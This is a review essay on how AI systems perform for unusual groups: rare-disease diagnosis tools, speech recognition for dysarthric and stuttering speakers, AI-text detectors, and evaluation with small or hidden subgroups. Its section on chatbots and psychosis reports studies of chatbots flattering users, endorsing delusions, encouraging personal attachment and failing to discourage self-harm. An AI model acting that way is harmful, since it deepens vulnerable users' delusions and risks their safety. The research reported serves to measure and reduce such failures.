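When Jiang and colleagues selected a tenth of the patients with ultra-rare diseases by top score, their ranker was correct for 45.8% of them, compared with 81.0% when they selected a tenth by the gap. The number and informativeness of a patient's findings explained 92% of the variation in the top score, so the top score mostly measured how thorough the patient's description was.

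The gap also helped with Exomiser, whose accuracy was 29.0% in the tenth of patients selected by the gap, compared with 13.3% overall. Exomiser's top score couldn't be used to select a tenth because 228 patients were tied. The 81.0% figure has the same weakness as the ranker's overall score, and it falls to 12.3% under the harsher correction. The improvement over the ranker's own average is more dependable, staying between 2.4 and 3.3 times across the whole range of corrections.

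Subtracting the shared part also hides when every disease matches a patient poorly, which is a sign that the patient's disease may be missing from the catalogue. Even then, the best match can still be well ahead of the next. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues matched scientific claims to research abstracts and deleted some of the relevant abstracts. The gap between the best match and the next was the worst of three signals for detecting that no relevant abstract was left. All their rare-disease patients had a diagnosis in the catalogue, but real patients may not. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 260 to 280 newly identified rare diseases a year.

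A hospital can't tell from the scores alone which signal to use. Jiang and colleagues prove this with two imaginary situations that have identical scores. In one, the right answers are in the cases with the largest gaps, and in the other they are in the cases with the highest top scores. A hospital can distinguish the two situations only by using cases with known diagnoses.

### Patients with few recorded findings

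The gap flagged the first suggestion as reliable for none of the 217 sampled patients with one or two recorded findings, compared with 24.6% of patients with more than 15. Yet the ranker was not much worse for the 217. It ranked the correct disease first for 19.4% of them, compared with 24.0% of patients with 8 to 11 findings. About 42 of the 217 therefore had a correct first suggestion that was not flagged.

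Each matching finding adds a limited amount to a disease's score, so a patient with two findings can't produce a large gap between the leading candidates, and many diseases may share both findings. Subtraction removes only what those candidates have in common, and the differences between them still grow as findings accumulate. Patients with few recorded findings include those at a first appointment, those seeing a general practitioner and those in health systems that don't code findings in detail. Correcting for how many findings a patient has and how informative they are would lower accuracy among flagged patients from 81.0% to 70.7%.

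Jiang and colleagues propose that doctors should see the ranked list for every patient, with the flag as an extra. That may not protect unflagged patients. The paper cites research in which doctors missed more diagnoses when a model withheld its output than when they had no model, because they took the missing output as reassurance. A flag can also mislead. When the same threshold was used regardless of how common the patient's disease was, about 3 in 10 flagged patients had a wrong first suggestion, although nearly three quarters of those wrong suggestions pointed to the right gene.

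### Why published results disagree

*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) calls earlier results on language models and rare diseases mixed and often contradictory. Later results also conflict. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Reese, Chimirri and colleagues report that language models are less accurate than traditional decision support tools at diagnosing rare diseases. But Chen and colleagues report that their language model, RaDaR, beat both the traditional tools and other language models on the same patients.

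Part of the conflict comes from how many suggestions a tool may make. Chen and colleagues' main measure counts a case as correct if the right disease is among five suggestions. RaDaR beat every traditional tool by that measure on RareBench, another collection of cases, but LIRICAL, a traditional tool, beat every language model there when only the first suggestion counted.

The input matters even more. Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR at three Chinese hospitals, once with the written medical record and once with only a list of standard findings. They also tested DeepRare, a system by Zhao and colleagues in which a language model uses more than 40 search and analysis tools. The figures show the share of patients whose disease was among the top five suggestions.

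| Hospital | RaDaR, written record | RaDaR, findings only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 66.9% | 35.1% | 32.2% |
| Xuanwu | 72.6% | 28.6% | 37.1% |
| Xijing | 84.1% | 55.6% | 63.0% |

With the full record RaDaR is far ahead, but with only the findings it is behind DeepRare at two of the three hospitals. Most of its lead therefore seems to come from details that disappear when somebody turns a story into a list. (RaDaR's developers also trained it mainly on written cases, so a bare list puts it at a disadvantage.)

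The stage of the illness changes results in the same way. In *RareLens*, a separate project, Xi Chen, Hongru Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the information available at a patient's first visit. It ranked the right disease first in 57.1% of cases, and in 81.0% once it also had laboratory and imaging results. With the same added results, the RareLens system, which combines the answers of several language models, improved from 65.5% to 88.4%.

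Tests on published case reports tend to give high scores. Doctors writing a case report already know the diagnosis when they choose what to include, and a model may have read the report during training. *MMRareBench* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models the text and images from such reports, with the diagnosis masked. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on diagnosis, with 76.6 out of 100. The scoring rules cap a wrong diagnosis at 20 points, so it must have named the exact disease in at least 71% of cases. Scores for planning treatment were much lower, and the best was GPT-5's 49.2.

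Hospital notes are messier. For *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted findings from the discharge summaries of 145 American patients, who had about 128 findings each, compared with averages of 4 to 19 in the collections that Zhao and colleagues used. The best of five open models, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the right disease first for 20.3% of the 192 diagnoses and in its top ten for 40.1%. Eiz AlDin and colleagues attribute the models' errors more to poor ranking than to missing information, because patients usually had at least one finding that matched their disease's profile. But a single match is weak evidence, since by their count some findings occur in more than 1,000 rare diseases.

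A longer list of candidates also makes a test harder. Jiang and colleagues' ranker chose among 8,553 diseases and Exomiser among about 20,000 genes, while *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports 3,134 diseases for DeepRare. Even a simple method can do reasonably well with 1,727 diseases and about 40 published cases for each. Islam and colleagues found that a classifier based on word frequencies put the right disease in its top ten 63% of the time, compared with 55% for their more elaborate system.

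Averages can hide large differences too. The final report on DeepRare, *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), gives an average Recall@1 of 57.18%, almost 24 points above the next best method. In Zhao and colleagues' earlier version, Recall@1 ranged from about 29% on 1,875 patients from a Boston hospital to about 76% on 146 cases uploaded by patients or scientists. Across the seven public collections, the average is about 58% if each collection counts equally and about 46% if each patient does. The earlier version also reports 100% accuracy on 1,013 diseases, but the test had only about two patients per disease.

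Medical training doesn't reliably help a language model with rare diseases. In Eiz AlDin and colleagues' test, a medical version of Llama was half as likely as the general-purpose Llama 3.3 to rank the right disease first. In Ning and colleagues' test, the best medical model trailed the best general-purpose open model by about 6 points on diagnosis, but by 29 points when combining evidence from several images. RaDaR's success may owe more to its training on rare diseases in particular. Many of the models in these studies are small or old by late-2026 standards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results on ultra-rare diseases suggest that larger models lose less accuracy on them, so current systems may do considerably better.

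### Doctors working with a specialised model

A model can score well on test cases without making doctors any better at diagnosis, so Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR in a randomised trial of 84 physicians from 28 hospitals, 76 of whom finished. Each diagnosed five cases from their own specialty, using internet search either alone or with RaDaR. Before getting any help, both groups were right about 12% of the time. Physicians using search alone were right in 28.0% of cases, and those who also had RaDaR were right in 49.4%. Both groups took just under four minutes per case.

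RaDaR also made physicians more confident when they were wrong. Those using it had high or very high confidence in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% for those using search alone. Combining these shares with the error rates gives about 33 confident mistakes per 100 cases with RaDaR and about 20 without it. RaDaR therefore added about 21 correct diagnoses and 14 confident mistakes per 100 cases. Whether that is a good exchange depends on what doctors do next. An unsure doctor will probably refer the patient or order more tests, but a confident one may stop looking. The trial used written cases, so it can't show how often doctors would do either.

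Chen and colleagues also ran RaDaR on the records of 113 patients, visit by visit, to see whether it would have suggested the right disease sooner. In 61% of cases it listed the disease before the doctors recorded any suspicion of it, and the average gain was 1.9 months. However, RaDaR could list up to ten diseases at each visit, so a doctor might not have acted on the right one. The gain is small next to the average 46 months these patients waited for a diagnosis, but 40 of those months had passed before they reached the specialist hospitals in the study. A model used by family doctors or local hospitals might save more time.

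### Reopening unsolved cases

The best evidence that AI can help people with the rarest diseases comes from patients whom specialists had failed to diagnose. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a study in the journal NEJM AI by researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI. They used o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI reasoning model that can search the literature, to examine the records of 376 people whose earlier genetic analysis had found no answer. Each record contained standard findings, a filtered table of genetic variants and sometimes clinicians' notes. The model proposed explanations with supporting evidence, and at least two team members reviewed each candidate. A candidate counted as a diagnosis only after a certified laboratory confirmed it.

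The model's leads resulted in 18 diagnoses, or 4.8% of the cases. These covered 10 of 100 children with neurodevelopmental conditions, 4 of 61 people with neuromuscular disease, 2 of 15 with early psychosis and 2 of 200 cases of sudden unexpected death in childhood. Someone elsewhere had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but the research team's records didn't include them. The other 11, or 2.9% of the cases, were new.

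One of the 18 patients was Kyra, whose muscles began to weaken when she was nine. Shortly before her 28th birthday, she learned that she had a form of myofibrillar myopathy, a muscle disease with only about 60 published cases, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026). In a case of early psychosis, the model flagged a run of low-quality readings on chromosome 22 as a possible sign that a piece of the chromosome was missing, although the variant table listed no such deletion. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion.

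These results are compatible with the low scores on ultra-rare diseases because the tasks were different. Jiang and colleagues' models had to recall a disease from a list of findings. The model in the Boston study had the patient's genetic variants, which greatly narrow the possibilities, and could look up diseases that were rare or absent in its training data. In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as harmful, but nobody had connected it to the patient. The model took about 6 to 10 minutes per case, according to ABC News, so a hospital could repeat the search as new research appears, which few specialists have time to do.

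The model also rated its own confidence. On solved cases that the team used to develop the method, its average score was 85.6 when it was consistently correct and 42.1 when it was wrong or found nothing. The scores helped reviewers decide where to look first, but OpenAI notes that they were not calibrated probabilities. Seeing the scores may also have influenced which leads the reviewers pursued. Spichak (2026), writing about the study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, warns that experts may defer to an AI even when it is wrong. Laboratory confirmation protects against a false diagnosis, but it can't recover a correct lead that reviewers dropped because the model gave it a low score.

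The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 18 diagnoses a fresh review without AI would have found. OpenAI acknowledges that similar reanalysis studies also report single-digit gains. The researchers didn't count the false leads or measure the time specialists spent on them. If the model proposed one candidate for every case, the specialists would have checked about 21 for each diagnosis they confirmed, or about 34 for each new diagnosis.

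## Behaviour a model misreads: people with unusual cognitive profiles

Software that judges what a person meant to say, or whether a student wrote an essay unaided, has to infer the answer from speech, writing or other behaviour. It relies on links between behaviour and meaning or authorship that hold for most people but fail for some. No laboratory test can check these judgements, whereas one could confirm or rule out each diagnosis that the model in the Boston study suggested.

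Voice assistants treat a long silence as the end of a request. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) notes that people with dementia need to pause mid-sentence to plan what comes next, so assistants cut them off. Suppose an assistant replies after one second of silence, and a speaker pauses four times during each request. If 5% of those pauses last longer than a second, the assistant interrupts about one request in five ($1 - 0.95^4 = 19\%$). If half of them do, it interrupts 94% of requests. The microphone measures the silences correctly in both cases, but the assumption that a long silence means the speaker has finished is wrong.

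### Speech that recognisers get wrong

People with dysarthria have trouble articulating words because of a condition such as cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or a stroke. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on 732 utterances from eight people with dysarthria. The best service had a word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by words spoken) of 0.9% for the two people with mild dysarthria, 17.7% for the two with moderate and 51.8% for the four with severe. Within the severe group, the average error rate across services ranged from 49% for one speaker to 78% for another. The services were of the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 generation, so newer ones may do better.

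A recogniser weighs how well a sequence of words matches the sound against how likely those words are in ordinary language:

$$P(\text{words} \mid \text{sound}) \;\propto\; P(\text{sound} \mid \text{words}) \times P(\text{words})$$

When speech is unclear, many word sequences match it about equally well, so the output tends toward common phrases, much as age estimates tend toward the average age. The model can then produce a fluent sentence that the speaker never said. GPT-4o occasionally responded to severely dysarthric speech with fluent text in another language. Instructing it to transcribe word for word lowered its error rate on such speech from 60.1% to 52.9%, which was still no better than the best conventional recogniser.

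A recording of someone who stutters can be correctly transcribed as the words they intended or as the words they spoke, with every repetition. Someone dictating an email wants the intended words, while a speech therapist needs the repetitions. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) scored 11 speech recognisers against both kinds of transcript on 3,430 speech samples. The best recogniser for intended words had an error rate of 13.9% on those and 22.0% on the words as spoken. A different recogniser was best for the words as spoken, with an error rate of 17.2%, but it came fifth for intended words, with 27.4%. Repeated fragments caused the most trouble by either standard. When one person stuttered while saying "I had therapy", the best recogniser for intended words returned "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat."

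The number of times a speaker repeats words or hesitates doesn't reliably predict how much trouble they will have with speech recognition. Among the 13 speakers in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026), the one with the most disfluencies had a roughly average number of transcription errors, even though the recogniser got only 30 to 56% of broken-off or repeated words right.

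Developers have often chosen between the two standards without asking users. *Cripping AI* (2026) mentions captioning systems that delete stuttered words by default. *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) reviews stuttering research and surveys 70 people, including adults who stutter and speech therapists. It finds that research priorities differ from what these people need, and it proposes guidelines.

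### Training on more speakers

Training on recordings from many people with impaired speech makes speech recognisers considerably more accurate for them. In *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025), teams trained recognisers on about 290 hours of speech from 369 people. On speakers and sentences that were not in the training data, the best team's error rate was 8.1%, compared with 17.8% for the best publicly available model without extra training. About three quarters of the test speech came from people with Parkinson's disease, so the average is a much weaker guide to accuracy for people with Down syndrome or cerebral palsy.

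The next challenge used a larger and more varied collection. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) further trained a public speech recogniser on about 950 hours from more than 1,100 speakers. For seven new speakers with Down syndrome, which usually involves intellectual disability, the share of wrong characters fell from 14.7% to 7.0%. They also grouped 124 new speakers by how many errors a different recogniser, Whisper, made on their speech. The table shows errors on sentences that did not appear in the training data.

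| Whisper's character errors | Speakers | Before extra training | After extra training | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

The people whom recognisers understood worst gained the most, but 30.6% of their characters were still wrong. Their error rate appeared to be only 16.4% when Nguyen and colleagues included test sentences that other people had read aloud in the training data. A buyer should ask for the error rate on new sentences, because users will want to say things that aren't in the training data.

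### Models adapted to one speaker

A model can also learn one person's speech. Huber and Kernahan (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, adapted Whisper to a single speaker with dysarthria. On text the speaker read aloud, the word error rate was 15.8% with 1.4 hours of recordings and 9.7% with about 100 hours. The speaker then used the system in a mobile app and corrected its mistakes. On a test set of these corrections, the error rate fell from 16.1% to 7.8% once training included all the recordings and 8.8 hours of corrected speech.

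Speech recognition models personalised to one speaker have helped people whom strangers can barely understand. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a Czech speaker who has severe dysarthria and a permanent opening in the windpipe. The system made half as many character errors as the standard model. It recognised isolated utterances more accurately than the speaker's assistants did on average, though in daily life the assistants can also use context. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025) used recordings made before a speaker's illness to generate artificial dysarthric speech. Training on this speech and real recordings helped cut the word error rate from 65–76% to 18.3%.

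Recording a hundred hours of speech is hard for someone who finds speaking tiring, but much less may be enough. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) cites earlier work in which most participants reached usable accuracy with 3 to 4 minutes of their own speech. Using other people's recordings can also reduce the amount a user needs to record. In *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (2025), a model already trained on many dysarthric speakers did better with 128 recordings of a new user than an ordinary model did with 256.

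A speech recogniser's usefulness depends partly on which words it gets wrong, and *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) concludes that word error rate alone can't show whether a recogniser is useful to someone. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the speaker says "how do you spell exercise". The transcript "how do you feel exercise" has one error and loses the meaning, while "how to spell exercise" has two and keeps it. Errors that preserve meaning are uncommon when speech is hard to recognise. Alsayegh and Masood found 1,857 transcripts with at least half the words wrong, and only 23 of them scored well on a measure of preserved meaning.

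### AI-text detectors and autistic writers

Several autistic people have reported that others mistook their writing for a chatbot's, as may have happened to Orion Newby. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested the idea on 59,947 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and some from general forums with similar personal stories. A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums as AI-generated and 1.5% of the others. Shorter posts were more likely to be flagged, so Chambers and Kelley also cut longer posts to 300 words, which gave rates of 1.7% and 1.2%.

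That is a difference of five posts in every 1,000, and it may not be due to autism. Chambers and Kelley inferred who was autistic from the forum each person posted in, and the forums' topics also differed. Mislabelling writers would make the gap look smaller. If autistic people wrote 80% of the posts in the autism forums and 5% of the others, and nothing else differed, the true gap would be about 0.7 points instead of 0.5. The difference in topics could make the measured gap either larger or smaller. The detector is also old, so its results are weak evidence of how Turnitin and other current products perform.

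The data also didn't fit the usual explanation for false accusations, which is that detectors tend to flag text with low perplexity (text whose next word a language model can easily predict). Posts from the autism forums had about the same perplexity as the other posts, or slightly higher, although some autistic people suspect that their formal or repetitive style lowers it.

The best-known evidence of bias in AI detectors concerns people writing in a second language. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. The average fell to 11.6% after AI had revised the essays, so the writers could have avoided suspicion by using AI. *Who Wrote This?* cautions that these results may not apply to current detectors. According to Chambers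 and Kelley, Turnitin reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words.

Even a small false-positive rate matters to a student who submits many essays. If the risk were independent for each essay, and the rates Chambers and Kelley found for 300-word posts applied, a student who wrote 40 essays would have a 50% chance of at least one false flag at the autism-forum rate and a 38% chance at the general rate. But a person's style persists from essay to essay, so the flags would probably fall on fewer students, some of whom would be accused repeatedly. A teacher might then take the repeated flags as confirmation, although the same writing style caused all of them.

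### Scores for ability and health

Some employers and schools use software to score people's abilities. Whittaker and colleagues warned in 2019 that AI was already informing decisions about who is fit for work, and asked which standards of "normal" and "ability" such systems enforce. If a program scores interviews from a transcript, speech-recognition errors can distort the result. For a candidate with severe dysarthria, more than half the words in the transcript may be wrong. A program that also treats pauses or slow speech as signs of low confidence would penalize the candidate twice for the same impairment. These risks are inferred from how such a program would work, and their size would have to be measured for each product.

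A single score can also hide an uneven profile. Suppose a student using a tutoring program has to both read and reason correctly to solve each written problem. Anna reads correctly 95% of the time and reasons correctly 60% of the time. Ben, who has dyslexia, reads correctly 60% of the time and reasons correctly 95% of the time. If the two skills are independent, both students solve 57% of the problems ($0.95 \times 0.60$), and setting more problems of the same kind would not reveal the difference between them. A program that adjusts difficulty to the score will give both of them easier problems. Anna may benefit, but the reasoning will bore Ben, and he may still struggle with the text. If the program read the problems aloud and Ben understood 95% of them that way, he would solve 90%, while Anna's score would hardly change.

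The same program can underrate a very able student. If she always solves its hardest problems, her score shows only that her ability is above their level, and the program has no basis for choosing something harder. Both students need a different kind of question, and collecting more answers from average students wouldn't provide it.

Medical software can make a similar mistake. Binkley, Reynolds and Shuman (2025), in *Health AI poses distinct harms and potential benefits*, point out that models use slow speech, slow walking, a weak grip and low cognitive ability as signs of frailty. In a person with a lifelong disability, these may be poor predictors of how well they would survive an operation. A model could therefore overestimate the danger, and a surgeon might not offer an operation that would help. They argue this point but report no error rates. They also see a potential benefit in using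 AI to match disabled patients with services in their own community, such as an independent living centre.

### Chatbots and psychosis

People in psychosis lose touch with reality and may hold delusions, false beliefs that evidence doesn't shift. Mania brings extreme energy and often an inflated sense of self-importance. If a user tells a chatbot about an exciting plan, encouragement is usually reasonable, but it may be dangerous if the excitement is a symptom. *Characterizing the spiral* argues that chatbots' answers rest on patterns that fit the general population and are unlikely to meet atypical needs in psychiatry.

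*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and then for personal advice. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT repeatedly supported these beliefs. He needed hospital treatment, but seven months after discharge he was well and working full time. Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions, but one case can't show whether he would have become manic without ChatGPT. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the existing reports can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen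 psychosis.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million (Raicu, *About Chatbot Psychosis*), so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people a week. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change such estimates. If its detection method wrongly flagged just 1 in 2,000 users without symptoms, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. The method could also miss people whose delusions sound plausible. The figure doesn't measure how many people became ill because of ChatGPT.

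A year later, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care there. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), they found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis was linked to using a chatbot, and 61% of them were in their first episode. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of the cases and had rarely set off new ones. The 0.013% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's percentage, because the hospital could count only patients who sought care and whose records mentioned a chatbot, while OpenAI counted possible signs in conversations. The researchers also used a rating system that nobody has clinically validated.

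Of the 28 patients, 24 (86%) sought care after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, although that period covers only a little over half the time studied. Flattery may have contributed to the increase, but far more people were also using chatbots by then. If flattery was the cause, misreading the user's state is only part of the problem, because a chatbot trained to please may endorse a delusion even when it could recognise one.

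### Whether newer chatbots respond better

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 92% of the time on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, according to automated scoring, compared with 27% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared it with GPT-4o on another set of conversations found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable answers. The clinicians agreed with one another about which answers were desirable only 71 to 77% of the time, so no model could satisfy all of them.

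*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Each model was given 589 conversation histories, each ending with a user message, and wrote the next reply. Another language model then judged whether each reply showed behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour in 50.3% of replies and GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. Larger models did not always do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than a smaller Gemini model, and Claude Opus 4.7 encouraged a personal relationship with the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%). The judging model matched human labels about 78% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

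Longer conversations made the replies worse. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. OpenAI had estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in long conversations. The two tests used different conversations and different definitions of a good answer, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a high score on a company's own test doesn't guarantee good replies to these 18 people. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) followed 15 models through 30 days of worsening delusions and found four patterns of response over time, which a test of single replies would miss.

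### Why simulated users can miss these failures

Testing a chatbot on real people in psychosis is slow and raises ethical problems, so developers often have a second language model play the user. They might ask it to act as a 30-year-old with bipolar disorder. If the model produces behaviour typical of that description, it leaves out most of the ways such people differ.

The effect can be large in the tail. Suppose the descriptions account for 30% of the variation in how people express themselves, and the simulator always gives the typical behaviour for each description. The standard deviation among simulated users is then $\sqrt{0.30}$, or about 55%, of the real one. If behaviour follows a bell curve, about 23 in every 1,000 real people lie more than two standard deviations above the average, but only about 1 in 7,700 simulated users would, so a test with 1,000 simulated users would probably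 include nobody that far from the average. Real simulators add some random variation, so the loss should be smaller, but this variation doesn't necessarily resemble the ways unusual people differ.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven user simulators with 1,000 real conversations on the same kinds of task. Real users averaged 150 words per conversation, while six of the simulators averaged between 309 and 2,102. Four of the seven made grammatical errors only about a fifth to a third as often as real people. Simulated users also tended to disclose more about themselves and give more positive feedback. A chatbot therefore had an easier task with them than with someone who writes little, makes mistakes and doesn't explain the background. These averages don't show how much less varied simulated users are than real ones.

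The resulting bias can make a chatbot look better or worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated customers with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated chatbots' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The simulators were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English. In mental health, a more detailed description may not solve the problem. *VERA-MH* (2026), which uses simulated users to test chatbots' safety, warns that these users might reinforce harmful stereotypes instead of showing the complexity of real people.

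Moore and colleagues avoided this problem by using real messages, but a recorded user can't respond to a new reply. If a newer model gently questions a delusion, the next message in the test is still the one the user wrote in response to the old chatbot. The test can therefore show that the newer model gave a better reply, but not whether that reply would have helped the person.

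## Measuring performance in very small groups

Testing a system on real people avoids the faults of simulated ones, but a developer may find only a few dozen members of an unusual group to test it on.

### What 30 people can show

Suppose a system serves 27 of 30 people correctly. The observed accuracy is 90%, but another 30 people from the same group could easily give a different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

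$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed accuracy, $n$ is the number of people, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which contains the true accuracy in about 95% of such tests. For 27 correct out of 30, the interval runs from about 74% to 97%, so the system might fail as many as one person in four or as few as one in 30. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side takes about 140 people, and halving that margin takes four times as many.

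A model that makes no errors in a small test group may still have a high failure rate. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no failures among $n$ people is $(1-f)^n$, which drops to 5% when $f$ is about $3/n$. Zero failures among 30 people is therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 people with no failures.

Small tests are more useful for finding problems with a system than for showing that it works well. If a system fails 20% of a group, a test of 14 people has a 96% chance of including at least one failure. The voice assistant in the earlier example failed 30 of 40 people with speech impairments. The interval for its failure rate is 60% to 86%, and even 60% would be unacceptable.

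The precision of a test usually depends mainly on the number of people, not the number of recordings. Alsayegh and Masood's test of speech recognisers used 732 utterances from eight speakers, or about 92 each. If errors on two utterances by the same speaker have a correlation of 0.5, the 732 utterances carry about as much information as 16 independent ones ($732 / (1 + 0.5 \times 91)$).

Random sampling is impractical for rare traits. Finding 30 people with a one-in-100,000 trait takes a sample of about 3 million on average, and about 4 million to be 95% sure of reaching 30. Targeted recruitment through specialist clinics, patient organisations or sports clubs can find the same number in weeks. But volunteers may differ from people who don't volunteer, and a recruited sample can't show how common the trait is. If researchers recruit 30 athletes with heart disease and 30 without, they can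 estimate how often a model detects the disease, but they need its prevalence from another source to work out what share of the model's positive results are correct.

### Groups that nobody labelled

The usual first step in deciding whom to recruit is to divide existing test data by recorded attributes such as age and sex, but combining attributes quickly produces very small groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 patients with diabetes that includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and six Hispanic women over 80. Even if a model were right about all six, its true failure rate for such women could be as high as 39%. Herlihy and colleagues note that evaluators often drop groups this small or merge them into a category such as "other", where one group's successes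 can hide another's failures.

Many important groups don't correspond to any recorded attribute. A dataset has hidden stratification when it contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs differently. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) tests three ways to find such subgroups.

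In schema completion, an expert lists the subgroups in advance and labels the test cases accordingly. A radiologist did this for 643 hip fractures. The model detected 98.1% of them overall, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones. The Wilson interval for the subtle fractures is roughly 76% to 96%, so 38 cases were enough to show that the model did worse on them, but not to measure precisely how much worse. An expert can also leave out a subgroup, and labelling every conceivable one is impossible.

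In error auditing, an expert looks for patterns in a model's mistakes. A radiologist audited a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model had apparently learned to recognise patients whom doctors had already treated. Its AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the cases had drains, the overall AUROC of 0.87 hid the weaker performance on untreated patients, who are the ones in danger. The audit found a subgroup that nobody had thought to list, but an auditor will probably overlook a pattern that appears in only two or three errors.

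The third method uses software to cluster cases that the model treats as similar, then compares the clusters' error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a reviewer could have spotted the problem. On X-rays of bones and joints, the known subgroups made up nearly the same share of each cluster. The method also considered only clusters of more than 100 cases, which rules out the smallest groups.

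A model can do badly on a subgroup that isn't rare. In the bone and joint X-rays, metal hardware appeared in only 11% of cases, but the model recognised those as abnormal very well (AUROC 0.98). It did much worse on degenerative joint disease (0.76), which appeared in 43%. Only 60% of those cases had originally been labelled abnormal, so many of the training labels were wrong, and adding more examples labelled the same way wouldn't have helped much.

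### Letting software search

Later methods search more systematically. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) represented each image using features from a general-purpose image model and the predictions of the model under test, then used software to divide the images into 15 groups. They first tried this on chest X-rays with two artificial marks added, each linked to the disease label. The software was given no information about the marks, but it found groups that revealed the resulting gaps in accuracy.

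On unaltered chest X-rays, the software found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were at about 90%. Dividing the same images by 20 recorded attributes, including age and sex, revealed no group with accuracy that low. Chance is an unlikely explanation because Bissoto and colleagues formed the groups on one set of images and measured accuracy on another, where groups averaged about 1,500 images.

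In photographs of skin lesions, Bissoto and colleagues found a group of 738 on which the model was only 5% accurate. Of these, 721 were benign, so the model must have called at least 684 of them malignant. This may be a result of the method rather than a sign of an unusual kind of lesion. The method groups images partly by the model's own predictions, which they weighted heavily for this dataset. The group could therefore consist largely of images the model called malignant, and where cancer is rare, most such predictions are wrong.

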